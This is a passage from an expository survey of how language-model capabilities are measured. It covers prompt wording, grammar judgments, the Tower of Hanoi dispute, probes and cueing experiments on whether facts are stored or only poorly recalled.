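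*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the models of late 2026. The team wrote 136 families of four similar prompts that are easy for people, and collected six replies to each prompt from each of 18 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly 97.8% of the time, and its chance of answering all four prompts in a family correctly four times each was 92.4%. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the figures were 93.4% and 73.7%. These numbers exaggerate how often the models fail in general, because the team kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

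They also asked whether the failures came from missing capabilities. If a model could not count overlapping objects, say, it should fail all four prompts in a family about counting them. But failing one prompt was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered all four prompts correctly in 80.5% of families, and would have done so in 77.4% if its failures had been unrelated.

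However, the models tended to fail on the same prompts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, while the other three prompts caused little trouble. The wording may not be what made that prompt hard, because more than half of the prompts include an image, and the variants could change the picture, the names or even the correct answer. About half of the shortfall in the family scores came from prompts that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others, even though the prompt was identical each time.

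Reasoning effort made a large difference for some models. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon got 97.5% of families entirely right at high effort and 55.1% at low effort. This is another reason not to generalize from GPT-5's results with minimal reasoning, although a few of the newer models lost almost nothing at low effort.

*AlienBench* (2026) tried five rewordings of a creative task, describing an alien planet, and Claude Opus 5.5's average novelty score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57. Each wording got only ten replies and the task has no right answers, so the scores are better evidence of what the model tends to write than of what it can do.

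### What a change of answer says about capability

When a model does well on a whole test with one wording and badly with another, the better score is usually more informative, as long as the better wording doesn't hint at the answers. Gemma-2 could answer about 90% of the ARC-Challenge questions, and its 25% result was due to the scoring method. One format worked across many questions, as it did for the imagined model that needed spaces between digits.

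Scores that take the best wording separately for each question are much less convincing, because guessing can raise them. Thakur and colleagues call a change from wrong to right a hidden capability, but a model that guessed afresh on each of 20 rewordings of four-option questions would get 99.7% of the questions right at least once. On MMLU, they found that Mistral-7B got 55% of questions right in the original wording and 92% right in at least one wording, and guessing could account for much of that gain.

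Consistent answers don't prove capability either. Item B in the table gets a wrong answer in every wording, and rewording the questions would not affect a model that always answered "A".

Whether to correct typos in test questions depends on what the score is meant to show. A tester who wants to know how much chemistry a model knows should correct them, because misspellings are a confound. If the model will answer hurried questions from the public, reading misspelled text is part of the task, so the lower score on the misspelled questions is the relevant one.

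## Does failing a prompted test show that the capability is missing?

Failing a test in every wording suggests that a model lacks the capability. Researchers have concluded this about grammar, nested sentences and logic puzzles, but each time others blamed the test.

### Questions about sentences

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested two GPT-3 models and ChatGPT on 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical. They gave each model every sentence ten times, preceded by the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The models answered correctly 57.2% of the time, while always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. They answered "yes" 74.7% of the time, which implies that they accepted about 82% of the grammatical sentences and about two thirds of the ungrammatical ones.

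The models were also inconsistent, with about two of a model's ten answers to the average sentence disagreeing with the rest. Counting only the most frequent answer to each sentence raised the share of "yes" answers even higher, to 85%, so inconsistency was not the main problem. Native speakers who judged the same sentences were much better at rejecting the ungrammatical ones and answered more consistently. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

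A child can speak correctly for years before learning what "grammatically correct" means, and the same might be true of a model. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy examined this possibility in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, using sentence pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

Their direct method computes the probability that the model assigns to each sentence, without asking it a question, and counts the model as right if the grammatical sentence is more probable. Suppose that after "Every child" a model gives "has" a probability of 0.04 and "have" 0.0004, and that it gives "studied" the same probability after either (these figures are invented). The sentence with "has" is then 100 times as probable as the one with "have", so the model passes.

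The prompted method shows the model both sentences and asks, "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" The tester then compares the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2." The model passes only if it connects "better" with grammar and if whatever made "have" improbable also affects its choice of a digit several words later, which training to predict text doesn't guarantee.

Hu and Levy tried both methods on six models and four tasks, and the direct method nearly always gave the best results. The less a prompt resembled plain text to be continued, the less its results agreed with the direct ones. Every model that did better than chance also did better when shown two sentences side by side than when asked about one at a time. Hu and Levy concluded that answering such a question wrongly doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. However, they tried only three kinds of question and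 gave no solved examples, which might have narrowed the difference between the two methods.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, then applied the direct method to Dentella's sentences. They paired each sentence with a new one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested. The models got nearly all the pairs right, except those with clauses nested in the middle of other clauses, where the human participants had also scored below chance (47.1%).

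They also repeated the question with the instruction that the human participants had seen, to answer C for correct and N for not correct. With this instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the humans, but the two GPT-3 models from the original study still performed near chance. Their failure to judge sentences was therefore real, but it didn't show that they treated grammatical and ungrammatical sentences alike, because they assigned the two different probabilities. Some of the original labels were also questionable. "Gary still perhaps drives to work" was labeled ungrammatical, although 43% of participants accepted sentences of that type.

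The direct method is easier in one respect because it always compares two nearly identical sentences. A sentence's probability depends on its length and the rarity of its words as well as its grammar, so "Every child have studied" may well be more probable than a long, correct sentence about a medieval manuscript. A model could therefore rank every pair correctly and still be unable to sort single sentences into good and bad, which was the task Dentella and colleagues set.

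### The gap in 101 languages

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared prompted questions with direct probabilities on 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. They subtracted each model's accuracy on prompted questions from its accuracy measured by direct probabilities. Among Google's Gemma 3 base models, the gap in the seven languages with the most text online was 0.473 for the model with one billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and 0.070 for the one with 27 billion.

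Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a gap of 0.473 means that the small model got at most 52.7% of the prompted questions right. A tester who used only prompting would have concluded that the model was guessing. The large model got 98.6% right when measured by probabilities and, given its smaller gap, about 91.6% when prompted, so a tester would have reached much the same conclusion with either method.

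How much a failure counts therefore depends on how often a model that has the capability would fail anyway. Bayes' rule puts this as

odds that it is missing, after a failure = odds before × P(fail | missing) / P(fail | present)

Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a capability, and a model without it always fails the test. If 90% of capable models would also fail, a failure raises the probability that the capability is missing only from 50% to 53%. If 5% of them would fail, the probability rises to 95%. For English subject-verb agreement, a prompted failure by the smallest Gemma 3 base model is almost worthless as evidence that the capability is missing, while a failure by the largest is fairly good evidence.

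In the 36 languages with the least text online, the direct method found much less knowledge. The largest base models averaged about 65% on it, not far above chance, so there was little knowledge that a question could have failed to bring out. When an undemanding test and a demanding one both give poor results, it is more plausible that the knowledge is missing. But the bare probabilities used in the undemanding test also understated what the models knew. When Chen and Jumelet put a short statement in the language itself before each sentence, such as the German for "This is a sentence in German", accuracy rose, most of all in these languages.

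After post-training, the largest Gemma 4 model scored higher on the questions (82.3%) than by direct probabilities (76.1%). The base model had scored 84.4% on the questions and 85.6% by probabilities, so most of the reversal came from the fall in the direct score. Part of that fall may be due to the format, because Chen and Jumelet placed the post-trained model's sentences inside a chat message, where a lone sentence is unusual. Still, direct probabilities do not always give the higher score, and a tester cannot assume that they are the better measure. The study covers only agreement, a small part of grammar.

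### Unequal conditions and task demands

A comparison between people and models can also be misleading if the two take different tests. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", even though "man" and "cabinets" come between them. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. But according to Millière and Rathkopf, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences.

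In 2023 Andrew Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few examples, to match the training the people had received. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. The examples may have taught the models something as well as shown them the task. But the people's training could have done the same for them, so the original comparison is not evidence that people have a capability the models lack.

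Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for features of a test that make it harder for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Wrapping sums in a story adds a task demand to an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. Young children often fail tests because of task demands, and Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that these demands would reduce the performance of less capable models more than that of more capable ones.

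They tested 13 open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction and grammar, they compared questions with direct probabilities, as Hu and Levy had done. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared writing an answer with forced choice, in which the tester only checks which of a few given answers is most probable. One reasoning task continued patterns of digits. The other had problems with a tempting wrong answer, such as this one: a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much is the coat? (It costs $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first.)

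Except in word prediction, they measured the gap between the methods in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. This stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Without this adjustment, a large model that gets almost everything right would show a small gap because there was no room for a larger one.

The gap shrank as models got larger in all four areas, although for the problems with tempting answers the trend could have been due to chance. The gap stayed roughly flat in the Pythia family, whose models had much less training data than the others. Hu and Frank then followed one model, OLMo 7B, through its training, testing it on digit patterns and word prediction. The less demanding tests showed its abilities earlier. When an ability seems to appear only in models above a certain size, the demands of the test may therefore be partly responsible.

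The chair-and-coat problems also show how an undemanding test can mislead. In forced choice, the small models gave the correct answer slightly more probability than the tempting one, while the larger models gave the tempting one much more. But the small models gave other, stranger answers much more probability than either. Suppose a model gives "$1.50" a probability of 0.02, "$3" a probability of 0.01, and nonsense answers nearly all the rest. Forced choice counts the model as right, although it would almost never write the correct answer and probably hasn't solved the problem.

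### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known of these disputes began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could vary. Developers train these models to write a long chain of thought before answering. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list.

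Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 5 disks. The models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, and their scores fell to about zero with a few more. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help, either here or in a puzzle about jumping checkers. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general reasoning abilities and might be close to a fundamental barrier.

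*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, identified a clear mistake in another of the puzzles. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the Apple team had counted the models' failures on it. The team removed those items in a revised version, but pointed out that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

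Lawsen's objection about length was weaker. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution takes about 2,600 tokens with 8 disks, 41,000 with 12 and 82,000 with 13, so only puzzles with 13 or more disks exceed the limit. Lawsen accepted that the scores collapsed well before that point and suggested that the models cut their answers short to save space, as one did when it wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may explain some failures, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with 10 disks, which require 1,023 moves, the first error typically came within about 100 moves.

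Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs worked, though there were few trials. This shows that the models could state the method. It is weaker evidence that they could work the method out, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, and it doesn't test whether they could carry out the steps themselves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the problem of length, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting from the current position. The model still failed with around 8 or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

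When River Crossing included only solvable puzzles, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a four-person boat. This is easier than the number of pairs suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

Dividing the Tower of Hanoi into stages shortens each answer, but every move still has to be right. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, then

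P(perfect solution) = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

Even a small chance of error on each move produces a steep fall:

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99% per move | Perfect solutions at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically none | 2% |

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its score falls from good to nearly zero between 5 and 8 disks, even though it is just as accurate on each move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It used a version of the puzzle with randomly labeled disks, so that memorized solutions wouldn't help, and asked models for the first moves for a tower of 10 disks. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the fall matched a formula for small errors that accumulate.

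A constant error rate doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 100 moves right with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12, and with a constant rate the first error should come at about the same point in both. Random sampling doesn't fully explain the errors either, because the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always took the most probable token. The design in *LEAD* (2026) could help locate the errors. The model gets the solution method and the current position and has to give one move and the resulting position, so a tester can distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the disks.

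*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that completed more than a million steps of the puzzle without a mistake. That capability belongs to the whole system. According to the paper, a single model will almost surely make an error in a long enough run.

The Apple result still shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out a long, simple procedure, even when the prompt contained the method and they had room to finish. Rewording the prompt did not remove this limitation. But the collapse in accuracy does not show that the models lacked the method or could not make the individual moves. The River Crossing results for six or more pairs show nothing about the models.

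### Probabilities and probes are tests too

If a model's answers to questions can mislead, researchers might hope to learn what it knows by looking inside it instead. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* used a probe, a simple classifier trained to sort grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using only the model's internal numbers. For syntax, the probe scored 97%, while the models' answers scored 56.1%. The probe also did better than direct probabilities, and the researchers suggest that it could serve as the ground truth about what a model knows.

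That goes too far, because the probe has learned from labelled examples, and some of its success may be its own. The researchers checked for this by training the same classifier on random numbers, one fixed set for each sentence. Their corrected score is

corrected score = probe's score × (1 + (0.5 − r) / 0.5)

where r is the classifier's score on the random numbers. If r is 0.5, the score stays the same, and if r is 0.6, it falls by a fifth. This is a sensible check for one kind of error. But it cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

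Direct probabilities are closer to what a model does, since it produces text from them. But they also depend on the tester's choices, such as which sentences to pair and what text comes before them. The chair-and-coat problems showed that the method with the highest score is not necessarily the most accurate. Many companies also do not let outsiders see their models' probabilities, so testers can only use prompts for those models. OpenAI withdrew access to most of the probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

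### Can critics blame the test for any failure?

Dentella and colleagues expected critics to call their question unsuitable. They replied that the models would have displayed a warning if they had been unable to do the task, and no warning appeared. This is a poor argument, because models often give fluent wrong answers without displaying one.

Their other reply, which is much better, is that if critics may dismiss any test that people pass and models fail, no result could count against the claim that models have human-like language abilities. Katzir's view that a model's failures are failures of competence avoids this problem, but only by ruling out in advance every other explanation for a failure.

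Testers can check whether an obstacle caused a failure by removing it, as researchers did with babies and with the chimpanzee Nim. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles, the model solved most of the rest. When they shortened the answers in the Tower of Hanoi, the model still failed at about the same puzzle size, which is evidence against the explanation that the answers were too long. Hu and Frank's prediction that task demands would lower small models' scores more than large models' was also testable, and it failed for the Pythia models.

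Sometimes it is unclear whether an obstacle in a test is separate from the capability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues found that models did as well as the average person or better. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a program they can run. People also have to keep count, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

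This reply can be proved wrong, because it predicts that a model with a counting tool should solve the shuffled puzzles. If the model succeeds, the tester still has to decide whether keeping one's place in an unfamiliar sequence is part of analogy. If the model fails and the critics keep proposing new obstacles, the complaint about unfalsifiable claims becomes justified.

Whether a failure matters also depends on the original claim. The GPT-3 models' failed judgments count against the claim that they had a human-like command of English, since people can make such judgments. But the failures don't count against the narrower claim that the models assigned higher probability to grammatical sentences than to nearly identical ungrammatical ones.

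## Can a fact the model fails to recall be told from one it never stored?

Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a fact nobody can work out by reasoning alone. A model that never stored this fact can only guess, but one that stored it may still answer wrongly. The two failures look alike, but more training text might fix the first, while the second requires a better way of retrieving the stored fact. Testers of language models rarely have a record of what was stored, equivalent to Tulving and Pearlstone's tape.

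Occasionally a tester knows that a model once answered a question correctly. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions a model had answered correctly before further training on a specialized subject and got wrong afterwards. In 77.3% of cases the new answer was merely too long or in the wrong format, and a prompt with four solved examples recovered 90.0% of the lost answers. The further training had therefore erased few of these facts. But this method works only for facts the model has already produced.

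### Ranking answers the model doesn't give

A model might be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one even if it would never write the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition of knowledge. They collect the plausible answers to a question, give each a score, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

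K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to text, such as the probability of writing the answer, with or without an adjustment for length, or the probability of "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. An internal score may also use the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. Gekhman and colleagues got theirs from a probe they trained to sort correct answers from incorrect ones. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if its average K is higher with an internal score than with any external score, by more than chance would explain.

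They give the example of the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma 2 9B produced these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
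| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Ranking by the probability of writing each answer puts the correct one higher in three pairs, so K is 3/8. Ranking by the probability of "True" does so in five pairs, and ranking by the probe does so in all eight.

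The experiment used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another language model grade them all. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

The probe gave a higher K than any external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, which is the size of a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, for example. It was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama 3 8B, partly because Llama was fairly good at judging answers when asked whether they were true.

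For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. Some of these rankings could be luck. A random ranking would put a given correct answer above four wrong ones, as in the Volvo example, one time in five, but would hardly ever put it above hundreds.

Hidden knowledge of this kind is hard to use. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that training with rewards for correct answers can make rarely sampled facts easy to recall without adding new ones, but the model must occasionally produce the correct answer for training to reward it.

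A more basic objection is that the probe may be detecting something other than knowledge. Comparing answers to the same question keeps the probe from merely detecting which questions are hard, but a trained classifier can still exploit differences in the answers' wording. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that when models generate the candidate answers, a classifier that uses just ten features of the visible text does at least as well as probes of the model's internal state.

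The same paper describes a task designed to prevent this. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the candidate answer gives its final position. The wrong answers are correct answers to other items, so a classifier that sees only the candidate does no better than chance (0.5). On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own verdict scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, which the paper reports as no hidden knowledge. The short-path results suggest that a model's internal state can contain more information than its output shows, though in this task the information was a partly finished calculation, not a stored fact. Without a similar control for facts, the 40% gap is best read as a sign that hidden knowledge may exist, and the amount is uncertain.

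### The passage in which the fact appeared

A tester can also look for a prompt that brings the fact out, without examining the model's internals. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* for 13 models, including commercial ones whose internals outsiders cannot see. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which most developers probably include in their training text. Each fact links two things, such as Oasis and the Boardwalk, in the order the article mentions them.

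Their encoding test recreates the conditions of training. The model gets the article's text up to just before the second thing appears, typically about 100 words, and has to continue it. In another version, a question replaces the last sentence. The model gives eight replies to each version and passes if more than half of the gradable ones are correct. If it passes either version, the fact counts as encoded. The original passage should be a very good cue, according to the principle of encoding specificity.

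The knowledge test has four questions and no passage. Two direct questions ask for the second thing in the fact ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"), and two reverse questions ask for the first ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). In each direction, one question is worded much like the article and the other more freely. A fact counts as known only if the model gets more than half of its gradable replies right on each of the four questions.

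Calderon and colleagues ran the knowledge test with and without "thinking", meaning reasoning that the model writes before it answers. They ran the encoding test only without it, so that the model could not reason its way to a fact it hadn't stored. The results sort facts into five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
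| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |

The strongest models in the study, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% without thinking and 11–12% even with it. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. Encoding failures were much more common in smaller models, affecting 85% of the facts in the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version.

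Failures on rare facts were mostly failures of recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

Reverse questions were also harder. GPT-5 directly recalled 74% of encoded facts when asked in reverse and 82.9% when asked in the original direction. The difference disappeared in multiple-choice versions, which Calderon and colleagues take as evidence that models store the link in both directions. But the listed options could also explain this, because a model given four bands can check whether each one first played at the Boardwalk, which turns the reverse question into four direct ones.

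The gap between encoding and knowledge is partly due to different pass marks. A model needs one success out of two to count as encoding a fact, and four out of four to count as knowing it. If it had an independent 93% chance of passing each of the four questions, it would count as knowing only about 75% of the facts (0.93⁴). A model that fails the recall test may therefore still give the answer to some ordinary questions, since it may have failed only one of the four.

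The encoding test may also overcount stored facts, because 100 words of context can help a model guess a fact it never stored. To limit this, Calderon and colleagues had a language model reject passages with guessable endings. The test can also miss stored facts, since a model that fails with one passage might have succeeded with another that states the same fact. So passing the test is good evidence that the fact is stored, but failing it is weaker evidence that the fact is missing.

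### Supplying the first token

A smaller cue reveals less of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish. The idea comes from research on people with a word on the tip of their tongue, who can often produce it once they hear its first sound. Their main results exclude single-token answers, for which the cue would be the whole answer.

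They tested 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on three sets of English trivia and search questions. Giving a model the first token of the answer corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of its errors, and more than 40% in all but the three weakest models. Every model gained more than three times as many correct answers as it lost. In a separate test in seven languages, the cue helped every model in every language, but it helped least in Arabic and Russian, perhaps because the first token in those languages is often a single letter.

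Other tokens didn't have this effect. A random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average, and the neutral opening "Given the question, my answer is:" changed it by less than one point in Llama 3.1 8B. Sok and colleagues also tried the most probable wrong first token. On one set of questions, it lowered the same model's accuracy from 66.3% to 51.7%, while the right token raised it to 86.1%.

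These controls show that only the right token helps, but that would be true of any hint. Someone who has no idea which city hosted the 1900 Olympics will guess better after learning that its name starts with P.

Sok and colleagues therefore designed a stricter comparison for questions where the right first token was not among those the model gave a high probability. They paired questions that asked for the same type of answer, such as two about places, and tested each question with both the first token of its own answer and that of its partner's. They focused on pairs where the model had given the two tokens about equal probability. If a token only supplies information, the model should continue from the right and the wrong one with equal confidence. They measured confidence by entropy, which is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens.

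The four models in this comparison continued the right token more confidently than the wrong one for 60–67% of the questions, where chance would give 50%. They abandoned their original answer about equally often with either token. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 74% of questions with the right token and 78% with the wrong one.

This is evidence that the models' response depends on more than the information in the cue, but the preference is too weak to show whether any particular fact is stored. Partial knowledge could also produce this preference. A model that had stored only that the host was a European capital would continue the start of "Paris" more confidently than the start of "Tokyo". Sok and colleagues matched the types of answer more finely for one model, which should reduce this problem, and that model still favored the right tokens in 69% of pairs, compared with 72% before.

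The cue helped more when the model had already been close to the right answer. It fixed about two thirds of the errors where the right first token had ranked second to fifth in probability, but less than a third of those where at least a thousand other tokens had been more probable.

### "Unilateralism" and the matched retry

The best-controlled cueing experiment is about vocabulary. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models definitions and asked for the word. For the belief that countries should manage their international relations without consulting others, Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. But when it had to choose from four words, it picked the correct one, "unilateralism", whatever order they were listed in. It also produced "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts when told that the word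 began with u, but in none of 20 new attempts without the letter. A wrong letter didn't help either.

Xia and colleagues say that this case was unusually clean. The whole study tested six models on 1,503 English and 903 Chinese definitions. The 21 attempts were one reply made from the most probable tokens and 20 random samples. A word counted as a failure if none of them contained an acceptable answer. Depending on the model, 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese words were failures.

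Failing 21 times doesn't mean that the model could never produce the word. A word with a 10% chance of appearing in each sample will be missing from all 20 samples about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Some failures would therefore disappear if the tester simply tried again, and without a control the letter would get the credit. So Xia and colleagues ran a matched retry, with the same prompt, the same words and 20 new samples, but no letter. This table shows how often the missing word appeared at least once:

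| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Matched retry, no cue | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The last row also counts one reply made from the most probable tokens. The correct letter added about 50 points in English, and the correct character added about 30 in Chinese. One success in 20 attempts was enough for a word to count, so the 61.6% is not the share of attempts on which a model given the letter will name the word.

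Ambiguous definitions don't explain why the letter helped. "Isolationism" is not an absurd answer to that definition, so the letter could have only told the model which of several good answers the tester wanted. But three of the researchers reviewed the English failures by hand, and a majority judged that 330 of 640 definitions pointed to a single word. The gain from the letter was about the same for these (50.5 points) as for the others (50.1).

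The multiple-choice test was less informative. Among the failures with a clear result, the models recognized 11.2 English words and 4.9 Chinese words for every one they didn't. But a model can pick a word because it fits the definition better than the other three. When Xia and colleagues replaced the correct option with another real word that fitted fairly well, the models consistently chose it in 28–41% of cases. Failing to recognize a word also didn't prove that it was missing. Given the first letter, the models produced 49% of the English words they had failed to recognize, compared with 63% of those they had recognized.

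The Chinese result is weaker, even though a first character usually reveals more than a first letter. The models may not know many of the Chinese words. The definitions came from a Taiwanese dictionary, but some of the frequency figures used to select words came from mainland China, so they may misstate how common Taiwanese words are for the models. On the strictest count, which required models to pass a harder multiple-choice test and define the word correctly, unrecognized failures outnumbered recognized ones in Chinese.

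The letter also failed to help on 300 English items that were not about vocabulary: 120 capital cities, 90 chemical elements and 90 products of two-digit numbers. It brought out 2.0% of the missing answers that models could recognize, compared with 1.3% for a wrong cue. Xia and colleagues say this is to be expected, because a model can calculate a product but has to remember a word. That explanation covers only the products. Each model failed on 96 to 101 of the 300 items, so most of the failures may have been products, in which case we can learn little from the result about recall of facts. Sok and colleagues found that first tokens do help with many factual questions, but they put the cue in the model's reply, while Xia and colleagues put it in the prompt.

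### Retrieval or a search for any word that fits?

The letter u could have helped in two ways. The model may already have linked the definition to "unilateralism", but too weakly to choose it over "isolationism" without the letter. Or it may have had no such link and found the word by searching for one that began with u and fitted the definition. Xia and colleagues call this second possibility constrained search and accept that they cannot rule it out.

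Several of the controls fit both accounts. Models given the first letter of an invented word never produced that word in 1,600 English trials. This shows that they were not building new words from the letter and the definition, but a search among real words would not produce an invented word either. A wrong letter should also hurt performance on either account, because it excludes the right word.

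Comparing the correct word with a decoy, a real word that is not the answer, is more useful. When given the first letter of the word, models produced English decoys for 14–21% of the items and the correct words for 53–73% of the same items. Most decoys fit the definition less well, though, so a search based on meaning alone would also favour the correct word. Xia and colleagues therefore looked at cases where both words fitted about equally well. The models produced the correct word in 61.8% of these and the decoy in 32.9%. Such a search would not predict this difference, but it comes from only 44 definitions, and the 95% interval runs from 8 to 48 points. In Chinese the difference was 1.2 points, which could easily be chance.

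A search should also be easier when fewer words begin with the letter. The cue worked for 65% of the words with the rarest first letters and 56% of those with the most common ones. This difference is consistent with a search, but it is small and may be due to chance.

According to Xia and colleagues, one can decide whether the model retrieves the target word or searches for it by looking for the word inside the model before giving it the letter. If the model retrieves the word, some trace of "unilateralism" should be present while it is still answering "isolationism", and that trace should be stronger than the trace of an unrelated word that fits equally well. If it searches, the trace may not appear until the model is given the letter. The measurement would need controls like those in the ant experiment, or the probe might find the word only because it fits the definition.

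Researchers could also control the training text, as Tulving and Pearlstone controlled the tape, by teaching a model invented words, half through definitions and half only through sentences that use them. If the model understands both kinds equally well, a search should work for both, while retrieval from a definition should work better for the words it learned through definitions.

Whether a model uses the first letter to recall an answer or to search for one that fits matters much less for vocabulary than for facts. To find "unilateralism" by searching, a model must have stored the word and have some idea of what it means, even if it gets part of the meaning from "uni-" and "lateral". So if the model produces the word after seeing the letter, it had the word stored either way. But a model searching for a host city beginning with P can find Paris without any memory of the 1900 Olympics.

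### How thinking helps with recall

Thinking can bring out a missing answer without a hint from the tester. This is surprising for facts like the one about Oasis, which require no calculation or chain of deductions. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model recall a fact it has stored.

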